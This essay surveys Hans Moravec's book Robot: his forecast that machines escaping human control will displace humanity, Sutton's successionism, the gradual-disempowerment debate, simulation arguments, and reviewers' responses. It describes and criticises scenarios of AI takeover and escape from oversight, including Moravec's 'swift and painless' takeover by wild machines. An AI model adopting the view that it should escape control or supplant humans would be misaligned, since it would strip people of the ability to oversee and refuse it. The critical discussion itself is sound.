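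Kulveit and colleagues also argue that if the state taxes AI companies to support everyone, it solves the economic problem by making citizens dependent on the state just when the state no longer depends on them. This is a strong objection to Moravec's plan, which relies on citizens' votes to keep the pension going.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply, finds the economic argument unconvincing. People will lose their wages, but some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, those may fall to subsistence because it is easy to make more AI systems, and governments could tax away more than half of anything above that. The reply accepts that power may end up with a few owners and officials, but it sees little reason for them to lose control too if their AI is aligned and honest.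 It guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since humans are selfish and often incompetent.

The reply makes a good case that somebody would stay in control, but that would do little to protect Moravec's pensioners in the Age of Robots, who, unlike workers, could not earn more if they lost their savings. The reply also depends on alignment, which for Moravec means that the corporate laws work as the voters intended.

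*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Moravec assumes much the same, but a long political fight over the pension could interrupt the investment his robots require.

### The case for giving way

Moravec did not expect humanity's retirement to last, even if all the controls worked. His argument for accepting this combines a forecast, a value judgement and advice, and each needs its own support.

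Moravec forecasts that machines will displace us. He writes, in a passage that Joy quotes, that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", and gives the example of South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost wiped out after North and South America joined. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. Taxes give people some "breathing room", perhaps for a long while.

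In his synopsis of the book, Moravec compares tame superintelligences to grown children who look after elderly parents. He writes that they could support us "for a while", but that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences beyond our constraints. He told Platt that these might arise if a company went bankrupt and left its research division in space with nobody to supervise it. He called the development of intelligent machines inevitable, barring cataclysms, but put the probability of his whole projection at at least 50 per cent.

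Moravec judged our displacement acceptable because the machines are our mind children, "ourselves in more potent form". He told Platt that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. He also argued that sooner or later something will happen that biological humans cannot cope with, such as the impact of a large comet, and that descendants who had changed themselves radically could live through it. He thought, too, that human life had already played out most of its interesting stories.

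Moravec advises us to give the machines "every advantage, and to bow out when we can no longer contribute". This does not follow from his forecast, because if displacement is certain, our help can only bring it forward, and if it is not certain, we could try to prevent it. It also does not follow from his value judgement, because people can accept that their children will one day replace them without wanting to hurry it along.

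Moravec expected all this to happen without a war. While people are retired, peace depends on taxes and built-in laws, and after that on the wild machines. He told Platt that their takeover would be "swift and painless", because they would be too advanced for us to know what had hit us, and that they would take an interest in us as their own past. Even if he was right about both, that would not give people any power to refuse. The marsupial comparison is even less reassuring, because people who cannot afford food die even if nobody attacks them.

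### Critics and defenders

Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted that computers powerful enough for Moravec's robots could arrive by about 2030, but he rejected the rest. He thought that even if people copied their minds into machines, the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He had learned from a career in software that people overestimate their ability to design things, and robots that can copy themselves would multiply any mistake.

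Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up research that is too dangerous. His best precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international treaties of 1972 and 1993. He admitted that robotics would be harder to give up, because it has obvious commercial uses and companies would resist inspection. Moravec thought relinquishment was hopeless. He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said that most of us would starve if technology went into reverse. But Joy wanted only to stop certain kinds of research, a much smaller step than reversing technology. If governments can do that, people can choose whether robots displace them.

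The best-known recent defender of succession, a view critics now call successionism, is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last claim is the weakest, because superior intelligence does not bring power automatically. Moravec's tame companies would be far more intelligent than the voters and would still obey them for a time. Sutton's conclusion is also milder than Moravec's, since he counts augmented humans among the possible successors.

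Sutton told Patel that the universe is passing from beings that reproduce without understanding how they work to beings that are designed, and that we should be proud of our part in this. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He thinks humanity's record is poor and warns against feeling entitled to keep control because we were here first. He also distrusts anyone who wants to decide the whole future, since people with different plans will fight over it. In a speech covered by the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he proposed "decentralized cooperation" instead.

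Patel accepted Sutton's four steps but did not find kinship reassuring. The Nazis were human too, he said, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted people to give AI sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents try to with their children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel doubted it, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education.

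Patel's point applies to Moravec as well. In *The Futurist*'s account of the book, Moravec says that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" because they will grow from us and learn our skills. But he leaves the future to machines that have escaped our control, and the 1993 article concedes that their built-in laws will matter less and less as they redesign themselves. So even if the machines start with our values because they descend from us, they may not keep them. Sutton even says that we can choose whether to regard AI as our offspring. If so, we can't infer how the machines will behave from the fact that we call them our children.

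The successors might also have no experiences. Moravec argued to Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says that it is, nobody can prove otherwise. But nobody could prove that it was conscious either, and this matters much more if the robot is going to replace us than if it is cleaning the house. Anyone who thinks that a future without experience has no value would have reason to wait because of this uncertainty.

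Moravec gave Platt two conflicting answers about whether people now alive would agree to any of this. He said that the free market would offer people a choice at every stage, first a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, and later one that talks like a friend. He also said that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is, and that those who disliked it would "get used to it". Somebody who buys a cleaning robot has not thereby agreed to the end of humanity, and neither has a neighbour who buys nothing. The comparison with children does not resolve this, because parents usually choose to have them, and one family's children do not prevent other families from having their own.

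Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a better principle than Moravec's, but it is hard to reconcile with the first step of Sutton's argument. If no authority can speak for humanity, none can refuse succession on its behalf, and succession will go ahead whether people want it or not. Even apparent consent might mean little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people adopt successionism because it justifies the power they are already handing to AI to compete with one another. In Moravec's world, the companies that stood to gain from succession would also be expert at changing people's minds.

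## What did Moravec think would come after humanity, and what did reviewers make of it?

Moravec expected that some people would want to become machines rather than enjoy a long retirement on Earth. They would replace their bodies and brains with artificial parts that could keep growing. In his 1993 article, he saw a danger in this, because a person who became a superintelligent robot would have a robot company's powers without its built-in laws. People would make the change in secret if governments banned it, but if governments allowed it freely, transformed humans might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

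Moravec proposed a compromise in which people could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough for a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might also let emigrants leave copies of themselves on Earth, altered so that the copies preferred to stay.

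Moravec used the word "Exes" both for the people who took this offer and for the space divisions of companies that had gone bankrupt on Earth. In *Robot*, he expected many of our descendants to become "ex humans" in a bid for immortality.

The offer gets worse the longer a person waits, because Moravec thought the space frontier would develop faster than Earth's heavily taxed economy. Established Exes might routinely eat people who left Earth too late, though some latecomers might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like graduates meeting company recruiters. People who never leave are also at risk. Moravec suggested that the tame companies could defend the planet, but if the Exes advance faster, the defenders will fall further behind every year.

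### Life among the Exes

Exes would redesign themselves continually, and more than they reproduced. Natural evolution can't suddenly give an animal an iron skeleton, but a designer can change the material while keeping the plan, as engineers did when they replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes one body they might choose, a giant robotic bush whose branches divide until they end in trillions of atom-sized fingers.

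Moravec pictured an ecology of Exes. Some would hold territory near a planet or the sun, others would leave for the stars, and parasites would evolve from parts of larger Exes. They would trade inventions, skills and whole personalities. Most conflicts would end in compromise or merger, but an Ex that failed to keep up would probably lose its matter, energy and useful thoughts to its neighbours.

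He expected reputation to discourage cheating. A human can keep up personal relationships with about 200 others, whereas an Ex could remember its dealings with billions, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. Each Ex might have a "constitution", a set of general principles that it rarely altered and chose not to question, even while redesigning the rest of itself. Exes with effective constitutions would become more common and others would die out, so the constitutions would evolve by natural selection.

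Moravec concluded that ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law and that ex-humans would probably remain decent. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. His premises don't support a conclusion this strong. Reputation gives an Ex a reason to keep its promises to others that have something to offer, but no reason to spare a newcomer with nothing to trade. Where eating the slow is routine, an Ex loses no standing by doing it. And if Exes with ruthless principles spread faster than decent ones, selection will make ruthlessness common even if the first emigrants were decent and no one ever chose to become a psychopath.

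### From matter to thought

In the sixth chapter of *Robot*, "The Age of Mind", robots spread through space in a wave of colonisation and then disappear into "increasingly pure thinking stuff", according to Moravec's *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) explains why the robots would disappear. At first they grow by occupying new territory. As unclaimed territory shrinks relative to what they already hold, they gain more by using their own matter more efficiently, much as chip makers pack more circuits into the same space. Competition pushes them towards smaller and faster parts, until all the matter they control stores data or computes. In a passage from the 1995 interview with Platt, archived by Elon University, Moravec said the result would look like "a region of space glowing warmly", and that he did not think humanity would last long under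 such conditions.

He estimated how many minds this could support:

- A human brain needs less than 10^15 bits of storage. With a body and immediate surroundings, a simulated person needs about 10^18 bits, and a city of a million people needs 10^24.
- The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, it could store 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 such cities.
- With 10^11 stars in a galaxy and 10^11 galaxies, the visible universe would have room for 10^52 cities. Moravec wrote 10^51, a slip that makes no difference to his argument.

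These are limits on storage, and he did not work out how much energy the cities would need to run.

Moravec thought uploaded humans would do badly in this world. He compared one to a person in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, because a human mind needs a simulated body and has to picture data as familiar objects. To compete, uploaded people would first drop the details of their simulated bodies that they never notice, and later replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from AIs. He wrote that the resulting mind could no longer be considered human. Human decency may be among the things they replace, which is another reason to doubt that ex-humans would stay decent.

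### Are we living in a re-creation?

Moravec thought the superminds of this future would be as remote from us as we are from bacteria. But just as people sometimes examine a single bacterium, a supermind might sometimes recall a human event, and a powerful enough mind could recall it in such detail that the people in it would be alive again. With a tiny fraction of their effort, superminds could replay all of human history many times, with variations, while the original happened at most once. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly part of a re-creation, and most likely of events that never physically happened.

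This simple counting depends on several assumptions. Superminds must come to exist, and they must want to replay the past as well as be able to. The people in the replays must be conscious, and nothing in our experience may distinguish our lives from theirs. It must also be reasonable to treat ourselves as picked at random from everyone, original or simulated, who has experiences like ours. Moravec argued at length that simulated people could be conscious, but in the 1992 article he took the random pick for granted, and his only support for the superminds' interest in us was the comparison with bacteria.

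The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made these assumptions explicit. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calculates the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power, f_I is the fraction of those interested in simulating their ancestors, and N is the average number of such simulations each interested civilisation runs. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations. The product of the three numbers is then 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. If each runs only a thousand simulations, the product is 0.001 and about 0.1 per cent of people are simulated.

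Because N could be immense, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do are interested in simulating their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He does not say which. Moravec asserts the third, because his forecast rules out the first and he assumes the second is false. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, stresses that someone can accept the argument and still reject the idea that we are simulated.

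Platt (2007), in *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*, complained that Bostrom's concept was "identical" to what Moravec had told him in 1995. Moravec had the statistical idea before Bostrom, including the point that copies would outnumber the single original. Bostrom's three-way conclusion is different, and it is easier to defend because it doesn't require a forecast of what superminds will want. Bostrom cites *Robot* in his first footnote, but as one of several forecasts that machines might be able to support conscious minds within a few decades. In the 2025 FAQ, he traces his argument to his own work on probability and future technology.

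### Minds without machines

The last chapter of *Robot*, "Mind Fire", goes much further. Moravec thought he had not explained its argument well, and he restated it after finishing the book. Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, gives the opening steps, and Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, gives the rest:

1. A properly designed mind in a computer can be conscious, and a virtual world can be as vivid as the physical one. A single computer could therefore contain a conscious AI and the whole world it experiences.
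2. From outside, that computer is only a device passing through a series of states. An interpretation connects the states to the experience. The same pattern in memory can stand for a number, a piece of text, an air pressure or a belief.
3. The mind doesn't need anybody outside to interpret it. Suppose an experimenter builds a box that translates the computer's states into conversation, then dies in an accident that also destroys the box. Years later someone rebuilds the box from notes, and the AI describes its life in the meantime. It existed throughout, because it was interpreting itself.
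4. An interpretation is just a mathematical mapping from states to meanings. A large enough table can map any series of states, such as the ticks of a clock or the jostling of atoms in a rock, onto the life of any mind. Some mappings are too big to use, but Moravec saw no principled place to draw a line. There are therefore minds in rocks.
5. If the table can do all the work, the rock is unnecessary too. Minds and worlds exist as abstract structures, in the way that Plato thought numbers exist, and a computer is only a means of looking at them. Our physical world is the abstract world that happens to contain us.

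The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the fourth step as an objection in *Representation and Reality* (1988). An ordinary object never returns to exactly the same physical state, so anyone can pair its successive states over a few minutes, in order, with the steps of any program. By that standard the object has run the program. If running the right program were enough for a mind, every rock would have every kind of mind. Putnam thought this was absurd and concluded that a mind must be more than a program, while Moravec accepted that rocks have such minds.

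David Chalmers showed a way to avoid both conclusions in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. A calculator that adds 2 and 5 would also have given the right answer for 3 and 5, but a rock would not dependably follow the program under other conditions. Chalmers found that requiring this dependability was still too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial for its starting state can satisfy it for any simple program that takes no input. He therefore also required that the separate parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that those parts affect one another as the program specifies. A computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron can have this causal structure, but a rock does not.

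Moravec thought the mechanics didn't matter. He argued that if engineers move a running simulation to a completely different computer, its inhabitants notice nothing. That is plausible, but the new computer still has parts that affect one another in the required pattern. A rock's parts don't, so the example doesn't support the fourth step. His story of the lost translating box has the same limit. The computer kept working while nobody watched, so a new box could recover what the AI had done. Nobody could build such a box for a rock without writing the mind's entire history into it.

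Moravec came close to admitting this when he compared the set of all interpretations to a library of every possible book, arranged alphabetically. Finding a book there requires choosing every letter in order, which takes as much effort as writing it. He agreed that the library as a whole contains no information, but insisted that the characters in its interesting books are real to themselves. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that the reader wrote the book. Chalmers's requirement lets someone accept that computers can be conscious, even when unobserved, without accepting that rocks have minds.

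### What the Mind Fire would do

If all possible worlds exist, something has to explain why we find ourselves in such an orderly one. Moravec answered that we are most likely to be in the simplest world that can produce us, just as we come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456. He offered this as a hint, supporting it with the analogy but not deriving it.

Moravec thought our descendants might learn to move between worlds, which is how physical law would lose its primacy in the Mind Fire. He imagined a being with a body it could adjust to work at a slightly higher speed of light. It should then find itself in a universe where light travels faster, because it could not exist in any other. Its friends would see only a "suicide by tuning knob". Moravec conceded that the device was far more likely to fail, but he hoped that minds with fine control over large regions of the universe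 might manage something similar.

He also borrowed an ending from the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. In their account, intelligence fills the universe before it collapses, and the collapse supplies enough energy for an infinite amount of thought, including the re-creation of every past moment. Tipler and Barrow suggested that this final act of understanding makes our universe real. The scheme requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse. In 1998, the year of Moravec's essay, two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion was speeding up, which counts against such a collapse.

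Moravec concluded that death can't end an individual's experience. He reasoned that we always find ourselves in some world where we exist, so when the body fails, consciousness continues in the next simplest world that can support it. He could not guess what that would be like, though he mentioned the minds of superintelligent successors as one possibility.

Moravec's view of cruelty is harder to accept. He accepted that if suffering minds exist whether or not anyone simulates them, a person who runs a simulation full of pain is only observing it, and is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes unhappy characters. He thought such simulations mattered only for their effects on our own future, since they might warp the people who watched them or let tortured minds escape into computer networks. Anyone who thinks the pain itself matters has a reason to reject his argument.

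The argument also undermines other parts of Moravec's work. If every possible mind exists anyway, a replay doesn't create anyone, and it is unclear why the number of replays should affect the odds that we are in one. There would also be little point in giving our mind children every advantage for their own sake, because they would exist whatever we did.

### The reviews

The book attracted wide attention. *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, a list on Moravec's website, has 18 entries dated from autumn 1998 to May 2000, including reviews in *Nature*, *The Washington Post* and the science fiction magazine *Analog*.

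The philosopher Colin McGinn was the most hostile to the book's philosophy. He reviewed it in *The New York Times* together with new books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Neil Gershenfeld. According to Tech Monitor, McGinn criticised all three for relying on the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, and for assuming that engineers can build a conscious machine when nobody knows how brains produce consciousness. He also invoked John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The man understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concludes that a computer following a program understands nothing either.

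Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that the man is only one working part of the room. The man would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation, and the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. If anything, 50,000 years is too low, because at the book's figure of 10^14 instructions a second for a brain, a man carrying out one instruction each second would need about three million years.

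This is a good answer to Searle, because the room as a whole could understand Chinese even if the man does not. But it doesn't prove that the room understands anything, and it doesn't answer McGinn's point about our ignorance. McGinn had called the last chapter "bizarre and incomprehensible", and Moravec remarked that a reader who rejected the first step would naturally have trouble with steps two, three and four. But readers who accept the first step can have trouble with the later ones too. Chalmers, for example, thinks a computer could be conscious but rejects the idea that rocks have minds.

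The review in *Nature*, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti, 1999), was much friendlier. Casti reviewed Moravec's and Kurzweil's books together and wrote that all the available evidence supported the accelerating growth of computing. If so, he thought, machines would soon replace humans as the leading intellectual force on Earth. He recommended both books and left readers to decide whether uploading was a nightmare or a utopian fantasy. He did not discuss the argument about interpretation and existence.

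Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, divided *Robot* into a "sober" book about robotics and a "lotus-eating" one about the future. He found the first informative, but wrote that AI and robotics had delivered far less than promised and that Moravec was "not always candid" about this. He had the "gravest doubts" about the four generations of robots, but enjoyed the space chapters as bold conjecture backed by serious engineering. He thought the logic failed only when Moravec turned to metaphysics. There he used Putnam's objection, with a waterfall in place of the rock, and asked why robots should labour to turn the universe into mind if it is already mind.

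Even Greg Burch, who shared Moravec's hopes, had reservations about the ending. Burch was a director of the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Burch (1998), in *BOOK*, recommended *Robot* as a history of AI and an account of the state of the art, but found the last part "a little out of place". He thought the novelist Greg Egan had made similar ideas more entertaining in *Permutation City* and *Diaspora*.

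Killheffer, a longtime champion of AI, wrote in *Books*, a column in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, that he trusted Moravec's practical forecasts because Moravec had spent decades on robot vision and navigation. He also agreed in principle that machines could be our cultural children. Yet he resisted a future in which humans would never explore the stars, though he was unsure whether this was more than nostalgia. He decided that no species should accept extinction without a fight, and suggested that people might choose not to build the robots.
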